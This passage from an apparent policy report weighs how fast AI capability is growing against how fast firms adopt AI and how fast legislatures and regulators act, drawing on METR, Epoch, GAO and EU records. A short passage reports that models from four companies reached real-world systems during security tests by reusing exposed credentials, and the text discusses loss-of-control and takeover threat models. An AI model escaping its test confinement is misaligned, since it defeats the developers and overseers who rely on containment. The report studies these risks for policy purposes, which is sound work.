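The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic merely got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. The best models are not now improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if AI assistance had added a second doubling. Epoch AI's *Have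 AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this idea some support by attributing the acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models.

The explanation also shows how an industry's trend can depend on which company leads it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the industry's total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

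Data from OpenAI make it harder to attribute all of the acceleration to reasoning training. In November OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted text from its own codebase before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason comes after this stage, so it cannot directly explain the change. Larger training runs could, however. The faster rate is also based on only some of the 13 models, and OpenAI's codebase is a narrow sample of text.

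The cause of the acceleration affects how long governments have to respond. If Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning training, its progress may continue at twice the old rate without getting faster. If AI is causing the acceleration, each better model could speed up development of the next. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's evidence for attributing most of the acceleration to AI would help decide between these possibilities, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

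### Google's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

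But the following month, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He made the comment in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. Because new ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. In that case, the index would stay steady even though AI was contributing a lot. Google's position may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. The index is better evidence about the pace of progress than Kavukcuoglu's statement, which was about the cause of the gains and gave no rate. If Google's index is sound, at least one leading company had not accelerated by October, and METR's result for Anthropic should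 not be applied to the whole industry.

### OpenAI's agents and Naam's gap

OpenAI has published more detailed figures on how its researchers use AI. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge results, and OpenAI expected the pace of overall progress to increase less than the amount of code or the number of experiments.

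OpenAI's November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) includes less flattering results. Agents can complete some tasks that take days, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed only 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

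Naam argues that results like these discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. Besides his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, he also compares the two companies' internal figures with the best models from any company. By extrapolation, those models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real tasks of only about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

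Naam responds to several objections. One is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the wider comparison, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare benchmark and internal results for the same models. Another is that the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison. Naam's benchmark figures are task lengths converted from index scores, and such conversions are uncertain for tasks longer than METR can reliably test.

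A third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the instructions leave out necessary information. A few such tasks can greatly shorten a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Suppose 19% of a company's tasks are impossible. A model then has to complete almost 99% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve, with a *β* of 0.6, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about 32, close to Naam's whole gap for OpenAI. The 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only about 1.7. Nobody has shown that the share of impossible tasks is that high, but OpenAI could test the idea by publishing both horizons and having people attempt the tasks its models failed.

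Unreliable agents can also speed up research if their work is quick to check. If an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, and a researcher spends 20 minutes checking the result and does the task by hand when the agent has failed, the researcher's average time falls from 180 minutes to about 117. Naam's gap is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can soon run research without people, but weaker evidence against AI speeding up research now.

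Cost may limit this kind of help. dprkay reads OpenAI's data as showing that agent use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. At that pace, it would exceed $7 million a day after another year. Even if OpenAI's true costs are a tenth of the listed price, he expects only a few more doublings before this use becomes too expensive to sustain.

### Who controls the evidence

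All these findings come from three companies with an interest in the answer. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Rapid progress might attract investors, and it also supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, so the company did not simply exaggerate.

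METR has interests of its own, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence that progress is speeding up could speed it up further. Naam nevertheless calls the secrecy irresponsible. A government could avoid the risk of publishing the evidence by reading it in confidence, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

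Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. Such access would help a regulator only if a company could not withdraw it whenever it chose. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

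## Adoption records: whether slow spread through the economy buys time

Even if AI capability doubles every four months, hospitals, banks and ministries change more slowly. Institutions may therefore have far longer to adapt than tests of AI models suggest, if they need to keep pace with the use of AI rather than its capability.

### The "normal technology" argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

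They first separate the steps between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and adapt to them. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the steps with a language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the law firms that adopt the tool.

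Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, use the electrification of factories as the historical example. Owners gained little when they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why they expect these limits to hold even if AI learns to improve itself. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in laws, habits and organisations, so better technical design does not remove them. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives governments many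 chances to intervene after a model is built. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025.

If they are right, the danger level for a harm such as mass unemployment is a certain level of AI use. The length of the response window then depends on how quickly use spreads, and METR's doubling times are little help in estimating it.

### What changed in 2026

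*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organisation, keeps the core of the argument. The organisation's founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and human and organisational change to determine how fast the effects arrive.

They now give much more attention to recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. By November 2026, measuring progress towards it was first on their research agenda, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. They still doubt it is close. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

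Kapoor and colleagues also want to lower some of the barriers that slow AI down. People often say AI will not quickly cure most diseases because new drugs have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a problem to solve, and ask how drug testing could become faster. A government that counts on slow adoption should remember that some of the barriers are rules it could relax itself, and that each one it relaxes leaves it less time to prepare for the next problem.

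### A billion users and a quarter of firms

Measured by number of users, chatbots have spread very quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. A month later, Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

Use by firms is much lower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that a quarter of firms now have, as have more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. The survey doesn't measure how much work is done with AI, so it counts a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a company that has reorganised itself around AI.

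Gallup, which surveys employees rather than firms, found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. Employees can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt one, which helps explain why the share of workers using AI is higher than the share of firms.

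Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's company survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Companies judged the effect themselves, and because the question covers effects of any size, the share with a large gain must be smaller.

These figures differ so much because they measure different stages of adoption. Anyone with a phone can try a free chatbot within minutes, but a firm has to change how people work before AI raises its earnings. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it in their guide, "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

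The guide's argument about user numbers has held up less well. It noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had just 200 million a year later, which suggested that growth had slowed sharply once curious early users had signed up. ChatGPT has since added another billion users. The point about how little people use generative AI is stronger. Narayanan's slides cite 2024 figures in which 40% of US adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

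### Output and jobs

Such light use would barely show in economic statistics. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save one hour in an eight-hour day, or 2% of all working hours. If firms turned all the saved time into extra output, and the gain built up evenly over four years, annual growth would rise by half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

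Economic statistics do not yet show an acceleration. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the journalist Derek Thompson had found that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. World output is still growing far more slowly than Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires.

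Thompson also found that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. A later, less reassuring study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people whom firms never hired, and the study names AI only as a possible cause. If AI is responsible, it can affect jobs before most firms have reorganised, because an employer who expects AI to do more next year can stop recruiting now.

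### A delay helps only those who use it

Slow adoption can postpone a harm without giving a government more time to react once the harm becomes visible. Suppose firms take three years to put each new AI ability to use. If AI reaches the warning level in January 2027 and the danger level in January 2028, the first effects appear in January 2030 and the serious effects in January 2031. A government that acts on test results in January 2027 has four years before the serious effects, so a law that takes three years would be ready a year early. If the government waits until it sees the first effects, it has one year, the same as if firms adopted AI instantly, and the law would be two years late.

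Real firms adopt at different speeds, which spreads the effects out and gives the second government some extra time. That delay may shrink, because a firm that has already rebuilt its work around AI agents may be able to switch to a better model without rebuilding again. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may come gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Today's adoption figures cannot settle that dispute, since both sides expect a slow start.

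### Harms that need only a few users

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the adoption argument to deliberate misuse. They concede in their May essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about computer security. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

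Events in 2026 tested this view. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

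Three weeks later they had. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise began only about three months after the Five Eyes warning, and the NCSC reported it roughly two months later.

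According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold in roughly half a year, doubling about every two months. AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches but not all, and a single burst is weak evidence of a trend. Still, over those months reported breaches grew faster than even METR's measure of AI capability.

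The NCSC's findings partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity was noisy and so easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. However, slow adoption holds back the defence more than the attack in this case, because good practice has to spread through thousands of organisations, which is the slow process *AI as Normal Technology* describes. A software maker can fix a flaw in a day, but a hospital that takes six months to install the fix stays exposed throughout.

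Defenders are also slower to use AI itself. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. Martin adds that automated defence is still too immature to rely on. Human help is scarce too. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) reports that some security companies are turning clients away for lack of staff and blame AI for the extra attacks, though others in the industry disagree.

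A government could try to keep the most capable models away from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay attackers only by that long. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which includes using AI to test the defences of hospitals and small agencies, and paying experts to report flaws. A few months may not be enough for that work. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. If Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate holds, attackers could have open models of similar ability during 2027.

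Biological attacks also need only a few people, but those people have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make each of these steps harder now, for instance by requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These physical steps may delay an attack even though slow adoption of AI by businesses does not.

### Harms that need only one developer

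A model can cause harm before anyone outside its developer has used it. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

These incidents were far smaller than the takeover Christiano fears, but they count somewhat against the claim that AI's risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not look especially hard. They may be right that it requires no scientific breakthrough, but four leading companies failed to confine their models to the tests.

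Outsiders may not hear of such incidents quickly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report them has important limits, and that similar cases could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. Adoption surveys would not reveal them either. Kokotajlo objects to economic measures because AI could become dangerous before it speeds up the economy. His objection therefore applies most strongly to a model that only its developer uses.

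The kind of harm determines which clock a government should plan by:

| Harm | What sets its pace | Effect of slow adoption by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and disrupted services | How quickly organisations change their work, and how early they stop hiring | Delays the harm, possibly by years |
| Automated cyberattacks | When capable models become cheap or open | Delays the defence more than the attack |
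| Biological attacks | When models can help, and how hard materials and skills are to obtain | Little or none |
| Loss of control inside a company | What the best internal model can do, and which systems it can reach | None |

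## Legislative and regulatory records: how long institutions take to act

Official statistics rarely cover the whole time a government takes to go from noticing a problem to enforcing a rule. They cover parts of it, such as the months between a bill's introduction and its signature, or between an agency's first public notice and its final rule.

### Writing a rule in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), it examined a random sample of 16 important rules that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years to complete on average. Agencies spent roughly two and a half years of that time before publishing a proposal, and the rest on public comments, revision and final approval.

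Of the sixteen rules GAO examined, the securities regulator finished one in eight months, while the Food and Drug Administration spent almost fourteen years on another, about drug labels for doctors. Officials wrote safety requirements for private human space flight in just under two years, so rules for new technologies are not always slow. Sixteen rules are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO had to use the agencies' own estimates of when each rule began, though staff had sometimes worked on the subject for years before that.

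GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years to issue, with an average of 93 months. On average, about 54 months came before the proposal and 39 after it.

OSHA must show that each standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. Its staff gather much of the evidence at workplaces, which they can usually visit only if the employer agrees. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. The agency's political heads typically stay about three years, and new ones tend to change its priorities.

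Deadlines helped. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those still took an average of 55 months, or more than four and a half years, while the other 49 took about 100 months. For at least three of the nine, Congress also waived some procedural steps.

OSHA is an unusually slow agency. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months for US rules and just over a year for the agency that runs Medicare. It argues that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. The campaign group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The two figures are compatible, since Public Citizen counted only those rules, and a few rules that take a decade raise an average much more than a median.

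A rule on advanced AI would probably take longer than most, because it would be new, expensive and contested. Agencies sometimes announce that they are considering such a rule and ask for views before drafting it. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with this extra stage took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without it. Legal Planet points out that the stage may not cause the delay, since agencies may add it to rules that are already complicated or contentious.

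None of these figures includes the time an agency takes to start work on a rule. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began most of its rules within two years of an instruction from Congress or a safety recommendation. If AI capability doubles every four months, as METR's tests of recent models suggest, it would double six times in two years.

### Passing a law

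In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of national governments have to agree on the text. The 415 acts that completed this process between July 2019 and mid-2024 took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*.

That average combines very different cases. Parliament treated 61 acts as urgent, and those that passed at first reading took 1.7 months. Without the urgent acts, the average was 24 months, and acts that needed a second reading took 39 months. Ukraine's parliament has a similar split. Laws that passed in one reading took an average of 63 days and those that needed two took 382, according to *Passage of draft laws during the 14th session* by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Ukrainian research group.

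The pandemic and the war in Ukraine do not seem to have made EU lawmaking faster in general. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), acts adopted at first reading took 17 months in the parliamentary term that included both crises, compared with 18 months in the previous term, when Parliament hardly used the urgent procedure. Without the urgent files, the later figure rises to 20 months, so non-urgent laws may have taken longer than before.

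The European figures cover only the time from the Commission's publication of a proposal to signature, so they leave out the time before publication and between signature and the law applying. They also omit proposals that never became law, including the 43 that the Commission withdrew in that term. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security was still unfinished in 2024, after national governments had twice rejected a provisional deal.

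Failed efforts are a bigger problem in American data. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) notes that only about 3% of bills in the Congresses from 2009 to early 2019 became law. A Congress lasts two years and unfinished bills expire when it ends, so the recorded time to pass a bill cannot be much more than two years, however long its supporters have been trying. The 2016 reform of US chemical safety law took 13 months from introduction to signature, but Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced his first version in 2005.

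Party conflict lengthens the process. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, studied 2,200 bills from 1949 to 2010 and found that divided control of government added 60 days on average, and more when the parties were further apart. That is only half of AI's four-month doubling time. Divided control matters more if it stops a law from passing at all. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributes much of that Congress's low output to divided control. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier* describes research that found polarisation was associated with fewer but farther-reaching laws between 1948 and 2020. Waiting a long time and then passing one big law is risky if the problem grows eightfold each year.

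Some legislatures are routinely much faster. Between 2007 and 2022, bills in California took 32 to 33 weeks from introduction to the vote that passed them, according to Plural's *Bill Passage Timelines in California*. The Polish parliament spent an average of 98 days on a bill in 2025, though experts quoted in Poland Insight's *Poland Cuts Legislative Output to 19-Year Low, Quality Debate Continues* considered that pace a weakness. When a legislature is this quick, an agency can easily take longer to write the detailed rules than the legislature took to pass the law.

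### The Montreal Protocol

Treaties take longer still, because many governments have to agree. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is among the most successful. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that did not bind them to cut CFCs. That May, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

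Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after that report. It came into force on 1 January 1989, and its first limit, a freeze on CFC consumption, applied from July 1989. The first binding international limit came fifteen years after the theoretical warning but only about four years after the observed damage.

The table sets these records against a four-month doubling time for AI capability.

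| Record | Sample | Average | Range | Doublings in the average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, from initiation to final rule | 16 rules, 2006–2008 | Just over 4 years | 8 months to almost 14 years | About 13 |
| OSHA standards, from first notice to final rule | 58 standards, 1981–2010 | 93 months | 15 months to 19 years | 23 |
| EU acts, from proposal to signature | 415 acts, 2019–2024 | 20 months | A few weeks to about 10 years | 5 |
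| Montreal Protocol, from ozone hole to entry into force | One treaty, 1985–1989 | 43 months | | 11 |

Five doublings is a 32-fold increase, so to have an ordinary EU act signed before AI reached a dangerous level, the Commission would have to propose it when AI was at about 3% of that level.

### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can act far faster in an emergency.

| Law | Event | Introduced | Signed | Days from event | Days from introduction |
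|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act (surveillance and counter-terrorism) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 23 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | 3 |
| CARES Act (US economic relief) | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 | 8 |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 (UK emergency powers) | The same | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 14 | 6 |

The measured time depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first confirmed case in each country, the CARES Act took 67 days and the Coronavirus Act 54. Official bill records can make a law look slower than it was. The CARES Act was one of the fastest major laws in American history, but its record spans 428 days because senators put its text into an unrelated tax bill from January 2019 that the House had already passed.

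Governments had done much of the preparation before each crisis. The Justice Department had sought some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers years earlier. British officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. The CARES Act sent loans through an existing programme for small businesses, so lenders could start taking applications a week after the president signed it.

Legislators also agreed on what they wanted to achieve. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. Members of the European Parliament accepted the urgent procedure because they agreed that the crises needed a quick response, and the proposals were narrow and often temporary. One of them, a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine, took 78 days from proposal to signature.

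Such agreement can fade while the crisis continues. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Under the Pressure of Deadlines and Crises* found that Ukrainian laws for joining the EU took an average of 403 days in the parliament's eighth session and 573 by the thirteenth. Members had already passed the obvious measures, and the agency suggests that fatigue and a loss of consensus slowed the harder ones.

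### What speed costs

Members of Congress had little time to read the final PATRIOT Act, which the House passed the day after its introduction. Congress set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which should have given it a second chance to examine them, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent.

The Coronavirus Act gave the police powers over people who might be infectious. In May 2020, prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged might be infectious. Officers had been given almost no time to learn the complicated new law.

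The EU's most controversial shortcut was Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies that lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without Parliament. The Commission used it for 14 proposals between 2020 and 2023. Parliament's committees complained that they often did not learn why the Commission had chosen this route or what the final text would contain. Parliament has since changed its rules to require an explanation from the Commission's president, and has tightened its own urgent procedure.

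### Whether a smooth rise supplies a trigger

Infections rose smoothly and quickly early in the pandemic. In mid-March 2020, they were doubling about every three to four days in Britain, so they grew roughly sixteenfold in the 14 days between the WHO's announcement and the Coronavirus Act. Parliament acted when hospitals were about to fill, although the growth rate had been visible for weeks.

AI capability grows much more slowly than that. If it doubles every four months, six days is about a twentieth of a doubling and 45 days is just over a third. A legislature working at emergency speed could therefore keep up even with fast AI progress, if something triggers an emergency response before AI reaches the danger level.

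Smooth progress makes AI easier to forecast, but it also removes the kind of event that has usually made governments hurry. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, no particular release gives legislators an obvious reason to set aside their other work. A sudden jump in capability would get their attention but might leave them no time to act.

Even if capability rises smoothly, its effects can arrive as shocks. A model only slightly better at hacking could bring down a power grid that its predecessor could not. If such an attack occurred when AI was at half the danger level, a legislature with a draft ready would have four months to act, enough for an emergency law but far too little for an ordinary one. If the first serious accident happened at 90% of the danger level, the legislature would have only about 18 days.

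Even a visible disaster doesn't guarantee a response. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees workplace safety, OSHA still had no rule on explosive dust nearly six years after federal accident investigators recommended one. Two years after the recommendation, a sugar refinery in Georgia exploded and killed 14 people, and three years after that, a series of iron dust explosions in Tennessee killed five. The explosions met the first condition for speed, an undeniable event, but OSHA had neither a finished draft rule nor an easy way around its normal procedure.

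### Faster instruments than a statute

A government doesn't always need a new law.

| Instrument | How fast it can take effect | What it needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | A draft and a majority | Speed leaves little time for scrutiny |
| Delegated rule | Usually one to eight years; at once under emergency powers | A statute that grants the power, and evidence | Courts can strike it down |
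| Executive order | The same day | Existing legal authority | Courts or the next president can undo it |
| Supervisory instruction | One to a few days | A licensing or inspection system | It reaches only supervised firms |
| Court injunction | Hours to weeks | A plaintiff, a legal right and evidence of imminent harm | It is usually temporary and covers one dispute |

President Trump's January 2017 order restricting entry from seven countries shows how quickly executives and courts can move. Officials began enforcing it the day he signed it. A judge in New York blocked deportations under it the next day, and a week after the signing another judge suspended its main parts nationwide.

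Supervisors can be nearly as fast when they already control a product. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, and the FAA grounded most of that model in the United States the next day. It could act without first writing a rule or proving that every aircraft was dangerous, because an airliner may fly only with a valid airworthiness certificate.

Emergency rules are a less dependable way to act quickly. US agencies can sometimes skip the proposal stage, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) explains, but they still have to prepare the text. The Food and Drug Administration once published a proposal and a final rule on ozone-depleting substances on the same day, after eleven months of work.

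OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, courts suspended or struck down five of them at least in part, and OSHA had not issued another by 2012. The last of the nine lowered the exposure limit for asbestos. OSHA had projected that six months of the stricter limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger over so short a period. An AI regulator that acted on an extrapolated capability trend could lose in court for the same reason.

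The mine safety agency has used a similar power more successfully. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court. GAO notes that the agency oversees a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a more lenient standard of court review. An agency that already knows an industry well can collect evidence for an emergency rule much faster than one that has to ask for access.

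### Standing powers and pre-set triggers

Most of the delay in these records comes from deciding who has authority, what evidence is enough and what should happen next. A legislature can settle those questions before a warning arrives. The process may still take three years, but an agency that has already finished it needs only days or weeks to act after the warning.

In the US Clean Air Act, Congress listed 187 hazardous air pollutants and told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate their sources, so the agency doesn't have to prove that each one is harmful before it sets a technology-based standard. The agency must also review these standards at least every eight years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no such list and must show a significant risk before it sets each new limit. When it tried to update limits for hundreds of substances at once, it finished the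 rule in 15 months, faster than any other in the Government Accountability Office's sample, but a court later threw out the whole rule.

The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten the cuts for chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they used this procedure to replace a planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Negotiators had accepted that the science would change and agreed in advance on how to respond.

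Other rules take effect when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, so nobody has to persuade a legislature during the crisis. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. American bank regulators must normally close a bank within 90 days if its capital falls below a critical level.

But a trigger can fail if it relies on a poor measure. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023, because its official capital ratios did not reflect most of the losses on its bonds. A trigger for AI could fail in the same way if companies control the evidence, or if the chosen test misses the ability that turns out to matter. Legislators could reduce that risk by using several measures and letting a regulator act before any of them reaches its threshold.

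Broad legal duties cover hazards that are not listed in any rule. Under the "general duty" clause of its founding law, OSHA can penalise an employer for a recognised hazard even without a specific standard. It used the clause against Walmart after a crowd of shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But officials told GAO that using the clause takes a lot of staff time and may not work for an emerging hazard, because they have to prove that the industry recognises it. Regulators would often face the same difficulty with new AI capabilities.

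### Rehearsals and AI assistance

Tabletop exercises let officials practise for a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, players act as governments and companies through several years of imagined development in one session. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. These games can expose poor communication and powers that officials lack, but they are weak evidence of how fast governments would react, because the organisers decide how much time passes between rounds and nobody has to draft a real order, clear it with lawyers or defend it in court. An exercise that timed those steps with the staff who would carry them out would give a government a much better estimate of how long it needs to act.

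Officials could also use AI to work faster. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The government reported that the tool sorted them into themes about as well as people did, and estimated that wider use could save 75,000 days of staff time a year across government. Reading the replies faster would not shorten the weeks that a consultation stays open.

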